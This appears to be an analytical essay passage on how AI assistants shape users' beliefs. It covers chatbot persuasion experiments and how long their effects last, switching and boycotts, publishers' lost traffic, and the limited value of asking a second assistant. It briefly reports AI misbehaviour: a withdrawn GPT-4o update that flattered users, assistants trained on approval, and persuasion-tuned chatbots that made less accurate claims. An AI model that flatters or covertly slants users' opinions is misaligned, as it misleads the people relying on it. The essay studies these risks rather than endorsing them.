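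The share of people getting information from generative AI rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. At that pace it would reach about two-thirds in two more years, though this extrapolates from only three data points. Even if the projection proved right, it would show how many people ask assistants for information, not how many get most of their information from them. For now, very few people get most of their news from assistants, and a minority of unknown size get most of their general facts and personal advice that way. Nobody has measured how many people, like Daniel, get most of their information from assistants indirectly, through others.

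### How far a conversation moves people

The feed experiments tested the effect of software re-ordering other people's posts, whereas an assistant can make arguments of its own. Researchers usually measure how persuasive an assistant is by asking people for an opinion on a numerical scale, having them exchange messages with a chatbot instructed to change that opinion, and then asking again.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters before three elections. More than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. People whose chatbot backed the candidate they opposed moved roughly two to four points toward that candidate on a 100-point scale, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods,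 can sway voters*. In Canada and Poland, where 1,530 and 2,118 people took part in 2025, the shift was about ten points.

The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. In the American experiment, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the chatbot backing her, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the one backing him. In Canada, people who talked to the chatbot backing Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to the one backing his rival, Pierre Poilievre.

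An assistant trained on its users' approval is more likely to agree with them than to argue, so the American results for people whose chatbot shared their views are also relevant. Their preference between the candidates hardly changed, but they became more likely to say they would vote. Among supporters who were not already certain to vote, that likelihood was four to five points higher after a conversation with their own side's chatbot than after one with the other side's. Agreement may therefore make people readier to act on an opinion even if it does little to change the opinion.

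The experiments in *Nature* covered a few political contests. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covered more than 700 issues, with almost 77,000 British participants and 19 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, led the study. A chatbot told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points out of 100, and one told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved them by almost 11. Under the second instruction, the share of accurate claims from OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from roughly 80% to 60%.

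In the same study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. The difference was 2.9 points, which implies about seven points for the message and ten for the conversation. Further training on the most persuasive exchanges made the chatbots more persuasive. A developer could therefore optimise for changes in users' opinions, as others have optimised for clicks and hearts.

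Ten points is less remarkable than it sounds, because campaign advertisements also do well when people have to watch them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with campaign videos made by human advocates. Their experiments, with 10,417 people and Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, found the two about equally persuasive. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or as an AI made no significant difference.

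A year later, newer models were more persuasive than campaign videos. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. One question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Compared with a control group, support was 20.3 percentage points higher among people who had talked to a chatbot and 13.5 points higher among people who had watched a short campaign video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the video's was 5.9. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault blanked the video, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from their earlier study.

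In their second experiment, the chatbots always argued against what the participant already believed. Effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The typical participant typed 68 words in the whole conversation, while the chatbot produced 757. Chen, Kalla and Le found no overall benefit from telling chatbots to rely on information, and for GPT-5 that instruction nearly halved the effect. Chatbots were persuasive in several large experiments, but what makes them persuasive is still unsettled.

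*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against professional canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. They competed in writing, which may suit a language model better than it suits people who usually work face to face.

These effects are larger than those of the altered YouTube recommendations that Liu and colleagues tested. But researchers told the chatbots to persuade people, whereas nobody had designed the recommendations to change viewers' minds. The chatbot results show what assistants can do when directed to persuade, but are much weaker evidence of what they do when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet. Participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia,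 2025), which could have made them more guarded or more willing to play along.

### What remains weeks later

A shift that disappears by the following week would not count as AI shaping. Several of these teams went back to their participants.

| Study | What people answered or did | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Views on British political issues | One month | 36–42% |
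| Lin and colleagues | Preference between Harris and Trump | Over a month | 26–34% |
| Chen and colleagues | Average of three immigration questions | Five weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues | Support for lower tuition | Five weeks | About 40% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Opinions | Months | 14% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | A new decision about donating | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

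The two rows for Chen and colleagues come from the same people and conversations, so the share that survives depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions only right after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the largest effects last.

The range for Lin and colleagues comes from two methods. The higher figure comes from checking whether the people who moved most on the day were still the furthest from their starting point a month later. This method detects small effects well, but it is less protected by random assignment, since a person might have moved for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Comparing the randomly assigned groups directly gives 26%, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero.

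A good part of the effect therefore lasts a month, but much less lasts longer. We can't tell from the experiments whether outside checks, such as newspapers and friends, caused the decline, because no team controlled what participants read or whom they talked to in the meantime. The effect would also shrink as people forgot the arguments and drifted back toward opinions they had held for years, and some may have overstated their change of mind at first because they could tell what the researchers were hoping for.

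In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the video's effect faded at about the same rate as the chatbot's, with 56% remaining after five weeks compared with 57%. This suggests the decline is not peculiar to AI, but forgetting and outside correction could each have caused it. Less of the effect lasted in the American experiment, which took place in the run-up to a presidential election with campaign messages everywhere, than in the British one, which covered hundreds of issues that most people seldom hear about. That difference is only weak evidence of outside influence, because the two studies also differed in many other ways.

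An experiment could separate the explanations by randomly assigning people, after the conversation, to hear the opposing case, discuss the issue with a friend, or do neither. It could also test whether they still remembered the chatbot's arguments. If people who remembered them well still returned to their old opinions, forgetting would not be the reason.

If AI carries most information, it matters why the effects of persuasion fade. Forgetting doesn't depend on other sources, so it would continue as before. Correction by newspapers, friends and other sources would weaken if those sources relied on the same assistants, and more of each shift in opinion would then last.

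Repetition can partly offset either process. Suppose one conversation a month moves a person by ten points and 40% of any shift survives to the next month. The total would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which no study here has tested and which seems likely to overstate the effect. Still, people use assistants far more often than once a month, so a single conversation followed by weeks of silence is a poor model of actual use.

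### Would anyone choose to be persuaded?

Laboratory experiments pay people to have a political conversation with a chatbot, and critics doubt that many would do so unpaid. Chen and colleagues develop this objection using the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Most research on chatbots measures only acceptance. Campaigns spend much of their money on getting people to receive the message, and people can ignore a chatbot more easily than an advertisement they cannot skip.

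To test this, the researchers advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user typed anything. A second campaign offered people a dollar to take part. Of the 8,253 users who saw that advertisement, 73 (under 1%) had a conversation of at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes.

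The researchers estimated that a chatbot cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they deliberately assumed that videos work only 1% as well in real life as in a survey, the lowest guess among 12 experts, and they did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median expert's guess of 14%, the same calculation gives a cost of about $7 per voter persuaded by video. A campaign that has to recruit people to argue with a chatbot would therefore probably do better to buy advertisements.

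Once an assistant is the ordinary way to look things up, plan a trip or draft a letter, people start the conversations themselves, so nobody would have to recruit them. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow for this reason, and Chen, Kalla and Le describe how someone who gained control of widely used assistants could exploit people's reliance on them for political information. The user's question need not be about politics. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, gave Science News the example of a person who asks about dinner and learns that the dish is Kamala Harris's favorite.

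A rough calculation suggests that slanted answers could affect many votes even if each answer had very little effect. In Simon's figures, 35% of Americans, or about 91 million adults, used generative AI to get information in the past week. Suppose every assistant leaned the same way, and a slight slant in everyday answers had one-hundredth of the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed for a full political conversation. That would come to about 45,000 votes, close to the total for their nationwide advertising campaign, with nothing spent on recruitment. The one-hundredth is an invented figure, and the real one could be zero. None of these experiments measures how much a slanted answer influences someone who had asked about something else.

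People do not necessarily accept what a widely used assistant tells them, and outside influences may still help them resist it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three exchanges to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. A newspaper that exposed an assistant's slant might protect its readers even if they kept using the assistant. The newspaper would first have to detect the slant, which is harder in scattered remarks on everyday topics such as dinner than in an open argument for a candidate. The warning would also make people resist the assistant when it was right, as ChatGPT was meant to be in that experiment.

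## Leaving or switching assistants

A person who dislikes an assistant can stop using it or switch to another. The economist Albert Hirschman called this exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), his book on how people respond when a company or other organisation gets worse. The alternative is to stay and complain, which he called voice. A company usually learns more from complaints, because it may never find out why a customer left.

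Leaving an assistant protects the user from its direct influence. The threat of users leaving can also protect those who stay, because a company that expects to lose users over a fault has a reason to fix it. This would help even people who pay no attention to how their assistant behaves, but only if enough other users can detect the fault and would leave over it.

### Noticing a reason to leave

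Users quickly notice an assistant that is slow, wrong or unavailable. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new models, found that opinion worsened after only one Claude release. A new weekly usage limit was one of the two main themes in those posts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that active users of seven assistants complained most about made-up facts and content filters.

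Users can easily judge an assistant's speed, but a gradual change in their own opinions is much harder to notice. A man who has slowly come to share his assistant's view of immigration probably thinks he has learned something, and he may be right. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, as with medical advice. Assistants are credence goods in their effect on users' beliefs.

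Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company retunes its assistant so that the people who stay use it 5% more. Total use falls only if more than about 4.8% of users leave. If half of those who notice a fault leave over it, nearly one user in ten has to notice before total use falls. Everyone would notice an assistant that took a minute to answer. But if only one user in a hundred notices a drift in opinions, total use still rises by about 4.5%.

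There is some evidence that people act more on what they know than on what worries them. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026. Zou works for Profound, a company in the AI search business. More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations. Those who knew had adopted an average of 0.34 more of five protective measures, such as temporary chats, than otherwise similar people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more measures. These are correlations, and they concern privacy rather than influence.

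Outside warnings can alert users to some of what they miss, but inaccurate warnings can work too. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in an experiment on economic misconceptions in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, gave Democrats and Republicans opposite warnings, telling each group that ChatGPT was biased against its party. The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28%, with no significant difference between the parties, and made people somewhat less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. A company could therefore lose users over a false accusation and keep users when real bias goes unreported.

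### Complaining instead of leaving

Users have already, by objecting, changed what an AI company offers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes how OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after users protested. The protest kept the model available for roughly six more months, until OpenAI retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

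This was the same model whose April 2025 update OpenAI had withdrawn because it flattered people. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined Reddit posts from the week after the release of its replacement, GPT-5, and found that at least 406 of 1,332 complaints, or about 30%, involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT. An earlier estimate had put such engagement at 1.8% of all ChatGPT use.

Some of those people may have been better off with GPT-4o, and the protest is not evidence that it had harmed them. It does suggest a limit to complaints as a check on AI influence. A company can learn from complaints what its users want now, as it can from ratings and hearts. If an assistant has changed what its users want, their complaints will reflect the change, and a company that acts on them will reinforce it.

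### Who uses more than one assistant

Leaving an assistant is easier for people who already use a second one. In Zou's survey, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Gemini for 25%. Other counts give quite different shares. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) counts each user once across apps and websites. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* gives Sensor Tower's worldwide figures for May. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) covers the American app market. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate of how often people open each of six chatbots.

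| What is counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main assistant of US users, June 2026 | 58% | 25% | 7% | Zou |
| Assistant users worldwide, May 2026 | 46% | 28% | 10% | TechRadar |
| US app market, April 2026 | 38% | about 25% | 13% | Apptopia |
| Sessions on six chatbots, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | EconoTimes |

ChatGPT has a much larger share of sessions than of users, perhaps because many people who have tried a rival still open ChatGPT far more often. Counting users can therefore make the market look more competitive than it is in practice.

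Estimates of multi-homing, or relying on competing services at the same time, vary just as widely. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% named different main assistants for different tasks. Awan and colleagues found that 82.4% of their respondents had used at least two in the past six months, but they recruited mostly through technology forums, and about four-fifths of their respondents used AI daily. Apptopia (2026) estimated from app data that about 20% of AI users use at least two apps, which could miss people who use one assistant on their phone and another in their browser.

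Even the 43% are mostly dividing up their work rather than comparing answers. In Zou's survey, Claude is the main assistant for 33% of coding, against 7% of users overall. A programmer who writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about her marriage still gets marriage advice from only one assistant. Because she already uses both, she could move her personal questions to Claude in a minute, but using both gives her no reason to think she should.

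### What a person loses by switching

A switching cost is the money, effort, stored history or convenience a user gives up by changing service. Awan and colleagues call these costs negligible for assistants. Money is rarely an obstacle, since about two-thirds of ChatGPT's users in Zou's survey paid nothing for it. But Awan and colleagues found that people who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. Habit could explain that gap, and so could a difference in taste between people who switch assistants and people who don't.

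Switching assistants gets harder with use because the assistant learns more about its user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. After two years, it may have a record of a user's allergies, unfinished tax return and preferred tone. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* argues that a company's lasting advantage comes increasingly from what it learns about each user over time, and less from how many users it has.

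Companies hoping to win users from a rival have tried to make switching easier. When Google launched its switching tools in March 2026, Sanglaji acknowledged in *Make the switch* that starting over with an unfamiliar assistant "can feel daunting". Google and Anthropic use much the same method. The user copies a prepared prompt into the old assistant, which writes out what it has stored about her, and then pastes the answer into the new one. Gemini also accepts a complete chat history in files of up to five gigabytes each, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

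Users can lose some of their data when they switch assistants. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* says that the import is experimental and that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. According to Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini Tools To Import AI Memories and Chat History*, Gemini imports only the text of old chats, not images, files or attachments. As of April 2026, Google did not offer the import for work or school accounts, or to anyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The Data Transfer Initiative, which works on moving personal data between services, describes its common format for conversation histories in *AI & Data Portability*. The format would make switching easier wherever companies adopt it.

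These tools make it easier to leave an assistant, but they can also carry its influence into the new one. Anthropic's prompt covers the user's instructions about tone, her stated preferences and her corrections. If she gradually taught her old assistant to stop disagreeing with her, the new one may avoid disagreeing from the start. The old assistant also writes the summary, so any mistaken picture it formed of her may pass to its replacement. Something similar happened on X, where people who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts it had helped them choose. A user who wanted a fresh start would do better to import her tax notes and leave out her preferences, though she would lose the convenience the tools are meant to preserve.

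### AI that comes with another service

A chatbot is a separate product, so a person can delete it without losing anything else. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026), a syndicated article, points out that AI also runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. Someone who distrusts the AI summary at the top of a results page may still want the results. To avoid the summary entirely, she might have to change search engines, and the new one may have summaries too. She can scroll past the summary each time, but she may read the first line before she does.

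Defaults keep people in a product without making them feel stuck. TechRadar counts Gemini's links to Google's phone software, search engine and office programs among its main advantages. In Zou's survey, people whose main assistant was Gemini gave switching costs less weight than other groups when explaining their choice. They were also the least likely to use different assistants for different tasks, at 38%. If the assistant is already on their phone and works well enough, people have little reason to consider how hard it would be to leave.

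At work, the employer often chooses the assistant. Zou found that only 28% of paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot were personal, with employers or schools providing the rest. An employee who thinks Copilot slants its summaries of company documents can complain to her manager, but she may have to change jobs to stop using it. The employer can still cancel its contract with Microsoft, but whether it does depends on what it notices. Employers are more likely to notice the price or the hours saved than a change in their staff's opinions.

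Public services are even harder to leave because they usually have no competitor. Suppose a benefits office uses an assistant to explain its rules. An applicant who suspects that the explanations discourage people from applying can't take their claim to an office with a different assistant. They can ask to speak to an official, if the office still provides one, or write to their representative. Both are forms of voice, and both require the applicant to know enough about the rules to suspect a problem.

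### Rivals, open models and a boycott

There is more reason to be optimistic about exit with assistants than there was with social media. Someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with people who stay there, but an assistant works just as well for a person whose friends all use a different one. Several capable assistants compete, most with free versions, and their market shares can change quickly. Claude's share of the American app market rose from 1.5% in January 2026 to 13.1% in April, by Apptopia's count. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk's Grok had grown from 1.6% to 15.2% of the app market in a year.

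Open-weight models let people leave more completely. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A person who runs one on her own computer sends no ratings or conversations back to the developer, and the developer can't change how her copy behaves by updating it. That breaks the feedback loop for her, although the copy keeps whatever tendencies it picked up in training. Few people seem to use this option. Many who choose DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, use its app, which is an ordinary online service. DeepSeek was the main assistant for only 0.6% of users in Zou's survey.

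Organised boycotts can turn many private decisions to leave into a public signal. The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026, partly in response to political donations by AI companies and their executives. Its organisers said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel subscriptions, the number used in the title of Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*. The campaign grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks after Anthropic had refused on ethical grounds. American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, published in the commentary newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reported a 13% fall in downloads and said that the campaign by then claimed 2.5 million signatures.

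The effect on ChatGPT's overall use is much less clear. Its share was already slipping before the Pentagon deal, and in December 2025 visits to its website fell 5.6% while visits to Gemini's rose 28%. Uninstalls later dropped back toward their usual level. ChatGPT's app passed a billion monthly users in May, even though ChatGPT's share of all assistant users had fallen below half in March. A company's share can fall without anyone leaving if newcomers choose its rivals, so the lost share is a poor measure of the boycott. The campaign was still active in June, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. By September people were opening ChatGPT more often than in any earlier month.

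Still, a large number of people left within days, which is good evidence that people can easily leave a chatbot when they want to. Their reason was the company's Pentagon contract, a widely reported public act that they could learn about without examining their own beliefs. For a boycott over gradual changes in users' opinions, someone would first have to measure those changes, and then persuade the people affected that the assistant was partly responsible for their present opinions.

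### Switching between similar rivals

A user who notices that her assistant flatters her may switch to a rival and find it no better if the rival's developer also trains on users' approval. Hirschman argued that in ordinary markets, when competing brands share a fault that customers discover only through use, people can spend a long time moving from one to the next. Each company loses dissatisfied customers but gains those of its competitors, so all of them are under little pressure to improve.

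Switching assistants helps more when a fault is limited to one company than when its rivals share it. If the owner of an assistant had it favor a political candidate, a rival with a different owner would probably not share the slant. The value of switching therefore depends on how much rival assistants differ in their errors and leanings, as well as on whether they have different owners. Switching also leaves the new assistant without some of the information the old one had about the user, unless she imports it.

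Competition could also reward honesty if users could tell which assistants were honest. A developer might advertise that its assistant contradicts people when they are wrong, and some users would pay for that. Users would need a reliable measure of honesty, but the standard sycophancy tests often missed the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced in experiments.

Leaving an assistant may even make it worse for those who stay, because it is no longer trained on the ratings of those who left. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model became readier to side with people in the wrong when a larger share of the users in its training wanted validation. Suppose two assistants have 100 users each, 30 of whom want validation. If 20 of the other 70 leave the first assistant for the second, the share who want validation rises to 37.5% at the first and falls to 25% at the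 second. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, further training would make the first assistant two or three percentage points more likely to side with someone in the wrong, and the second up to two points less likely. This estimate extrapolates from simulated users, and a developer could offset the effect by giving less weight to approval in training.

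## Competing sources, including other assistants

People can keep using an assistant and still avoid its mistakes by checking its answers against other sources. Suppose a woman asks her assistant whether a new bus lane has made her street safer, and it wrongly tells her that accidents have halved. Her local paper has the correct figure, but that only helps if she reads it. A national paper may not mention the bus lane. A community website may repeat the error because its editor copied the figure from the same mistaken press release that the assistant used.

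A rival source checks an assistant's influence only if it reaches the user, differs from the assistant on the point in question, and is independent enough not to share the assistant's errors.

### Who still opens the sources

In March 2025, 900 American adults let researchers record their web browsing. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), they clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

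Part of that gap may come from the kinds of searches that produce summaries. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and someone who asks how many feet are in a mile doesn't need to open a website. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same two percentages and says that such data cannot show whether the summaries caused the gap.

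An experiment gives better evidence of cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid Google's summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches where Google offered a summary, people who could see it clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results, and people whose extension hid it clicked 0.61. The summaries therefore cut these clicks by 38%. Agarwal and Sen, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, put the reduction at 39.8%. (The Pew researchers counted clicks differently, so the two sets of figures are comparable only as reductions.)

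Both groups searched equally often and were about equally satisfied with their searches. People who saw the summaries opened fewer sources but did not feel that they had lost anything, so they would have had little reason to complain or look for what they missed.

Even before AI summaries, people often read no source at all. In the Pew data, 85% of visits to pages without a summary ended without a click on a result, and summaries have made clicking even less common.

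The evidence for chatbots is self-reported. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, only 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. But those percentages include people who never use the service for news. Only 9% of the sample used chatbots for news, so the 4% amounts to about 44% of those users. Because both figures are rounded, the true share could be from about 37% to 53%.

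That is far more reassuring than 4%, though people may overstate how often they check. Among people who click through, chatbot users are also more likely than search or social media users to want to verify the news or learn about its source. These chatbot users mostly follow the news closely, and the habit of checking may not spread to less interested people as they take up chatbots.

People use search engines to check claims. In August 2026, seven in ten American adults said they at least sometimes get news from search, often to find out whether a story is true (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*). By Eddy's figures, 77% at least sometimes come across AI summaries there. Someone who searches to check a doubtful claim from a chatbot may therefore see a second AI answer before reaching a newspaper.

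Click figures leave out everyone who turns on the radio or goes straight to a newspaper's website, so they understate how many rival sources reach people. Haner reported that more than half of the Americans who get news from chatbots notice errors there at least sometimes, which they could hardly do without something else to compare the answers with.

### Fewer visitors for publishers

Publishers can supply a competing account only if they can afford to produce it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that at least half of the pages cited in Google's AI summaries carry display advertising. A publisher therefore often loses advertising revenue when a reader stops at the summary.

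Search traffic to news sites has fallen quickly. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that Google sent 33% less search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites in the year to November 2025. Media executives in the same survey expected search referrals to fall by 43% over the next three years. Newer data from Chartbeat, which measures web traffic, suggest that their forecast was optimistic. Google's referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep a decline as in the previous year, according to *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). This period overlaps with the year to November 2025, so the 33% and 40% declines can't simply be added together.

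Small publishers have lost the most search traffic. Over two years, referrals from search engines fell 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views and 22% for large publishers, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). A large newspaper usually has rivals that cover the same events, but a small site may be the only one that sends anyone to a local council meeting.

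AI summaries are not the only cause of these declines. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that total American visits to top news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But November 2024 was the month of a presidential election, when news sites get unusually many readers. Google also changed its ranking of ordinary results in August 2024.

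It is harder to show that the lost traffic has reduced original reporting. In *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News*, Carragher and Carley (2026) followed 1,364 American news websites. They estimate that monthly visits from search fell from 2.8 billion in May 2024 to 1.6 billion in June 2026. They also counted the names in article bylines, which fell from 157,000 in March 2018 to 38,000 in September 2026. That decline began six years before Google launched its summaries and continued from late 2020 while search traffic was rising, so something other than AI search must explain much of it.

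Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found no sign that newspapers had responded to AI by hiring fewer journalists, and editorial jobs made up a growing share of their vacancies. This is good evidence about the effects of early chatbots, but the main analysis stops in May 2024, the month the summaries arrived, so it cannot show how publishers responded to the steepest losses.

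Zhao and Berman also examined publishers' attempts to defend themselves by telling AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay off their sites. About 75% of the top publishers did this, and within six weeks they had about 7% fewer visits than comparable publishers. Some of the lost visits were probably from the crawlers, but a smaller panel of human readers showed a similar, less certain decline. A newspaper that keeps its work out of chatbots may therefore reach fewer people without winning back those who use chatbots instead.

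By Carragher and Carley's measure, American news sites differed from one another in what they covered about as much in 2026 as in 2018, despite the loss of so many authors. This result gives optimists some support, but the data leave out events that fewer than three outlets covered. That may exclude local and investigative stories, so the measure might not change if those stories disappeared.

### Which sources AI search picks

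Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, tested whether AI summaries give people more varied sources than they would find by themselves. They put the same 12,000 queries to Google in 2024 and again in 2025, collecting results for 243 countries. The AI answers were less varied than ordinary search results and linked more often to the thousand most visited websites. The AI answers also cited more sources with low credibility ratings, fewer left-leaning sources, and more centrist and right-leaning ones.

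Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026 and found, contrary to Aral and colleagues, that the sites cited in AI summaries were on average more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. The two teams used different searches and rated sites differently. Aral and colleagues sorted sites into broad categories, while Xu and colleagues gave each site a score, which can distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one in the same category. Google may also have improved its choice of sources between the two studies.

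Nearly 30% of the sites in the summaries did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. The summaries could give people more variety by linking to sites that most would never have scrolled far enough to see, but only if people follow the links.

A reader who did follow the citations would find mistakes. Xu and colleagues broke the summaries into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages it cited. About 4% of the claims conflicted with those pages, and for another 7% they found no support in the text they retrieved. Credible pages and faithful summaries seldom went together more often than chance would suggest, so a reader can't judge a summary by the reputation of the newspapers it cites.

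Google also decides which searches get an AI answer. Xu and colleagues found AI summaries for only 13.7% of their searches, and the rate was lower for politically sensitive topics. Readers therefore depend more on ordinary sources for the topics where slanted answers would worry people most. That protection could disappear quickly. When Aral and colleagues repeated a set of Covid queries, the share with an AI answer rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. Since the queries were identical, the increase must have come from Google's policies or technology.

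Chatbots differ in the sources they choose. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots from four companies on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. The stories came from six regional services in six languages. Accuracy ranged from 69% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day test, average accuracy fell by 16 to 17%.

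The chatbots drew on noticeably different sources for the same events, so a person's choice of chatbot affects whose reporting she gets. But all six were least accurate in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89 to 91% elsewhere, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet when answering Hindi questions. More than 70% of errors came from finding the wrong page or no useful page. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always answered correctly.

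These results cover a well-known broadcaster whose articles are easy to find online, and AI companies have since released stronger models. Local news in a language with few websites would probably be harder for AI models.

### What a second assistant's opinion is worth

It seems sensible to check one assistant's answer against another's. The value of the second answer depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistakes.

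Suppose several assistants each estimate the cost of a tax plan. Let n be the number of assistants, v the variance of each one's error (a measure of how widely its estimates scatter) and r the correlation between any two errors. If the errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates reduces the variance to v/n. If they are correlated, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. We can then ask how many unrelated assistants would give an equally good average. The answer is the effective number of independent opinions:

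n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For four assistants with a correlation of 0.6, this is 4 divided by 2.8, or about 1.4. The table shows how quickly the benefit of asking more assistants shrinks.

| Assistants asked | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

If assistants' errors have a correlation of r, asking any number of assistants provides the equivalent of at most 1/r independent opinions, or about 1.7 when r is 0.6. One assistant and one equally accurate newspaper with unrelated errors provide two. A person who has asked one assistant would therefore learn more by reading the newspaper than by asking three more assistants.

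The same idea applies to yes-or-no questions. Suppose two assistants are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the second will contradict 90 of every 100 wrong answers from the first. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it will contradict only 36, and the user will probably feel more confident in a wrong answer in the other 64.

The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, and the real correlation surely varies by subject. In Suzgun and colleagues' results, all six chatbots did worst in Hindi, but that alone is not strong evidence that they err together. If every chatbot got 21% of the Hindi questions and 10% of the others wrong, and its mistakes were otherwise random, the correlation between two chatbots' errors over the whole test would be only about 0.02. The correlation depends on how often they miss the same questions, which anyone can work out for breaking news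 because all six answered identical questions and the researchers released the answers.

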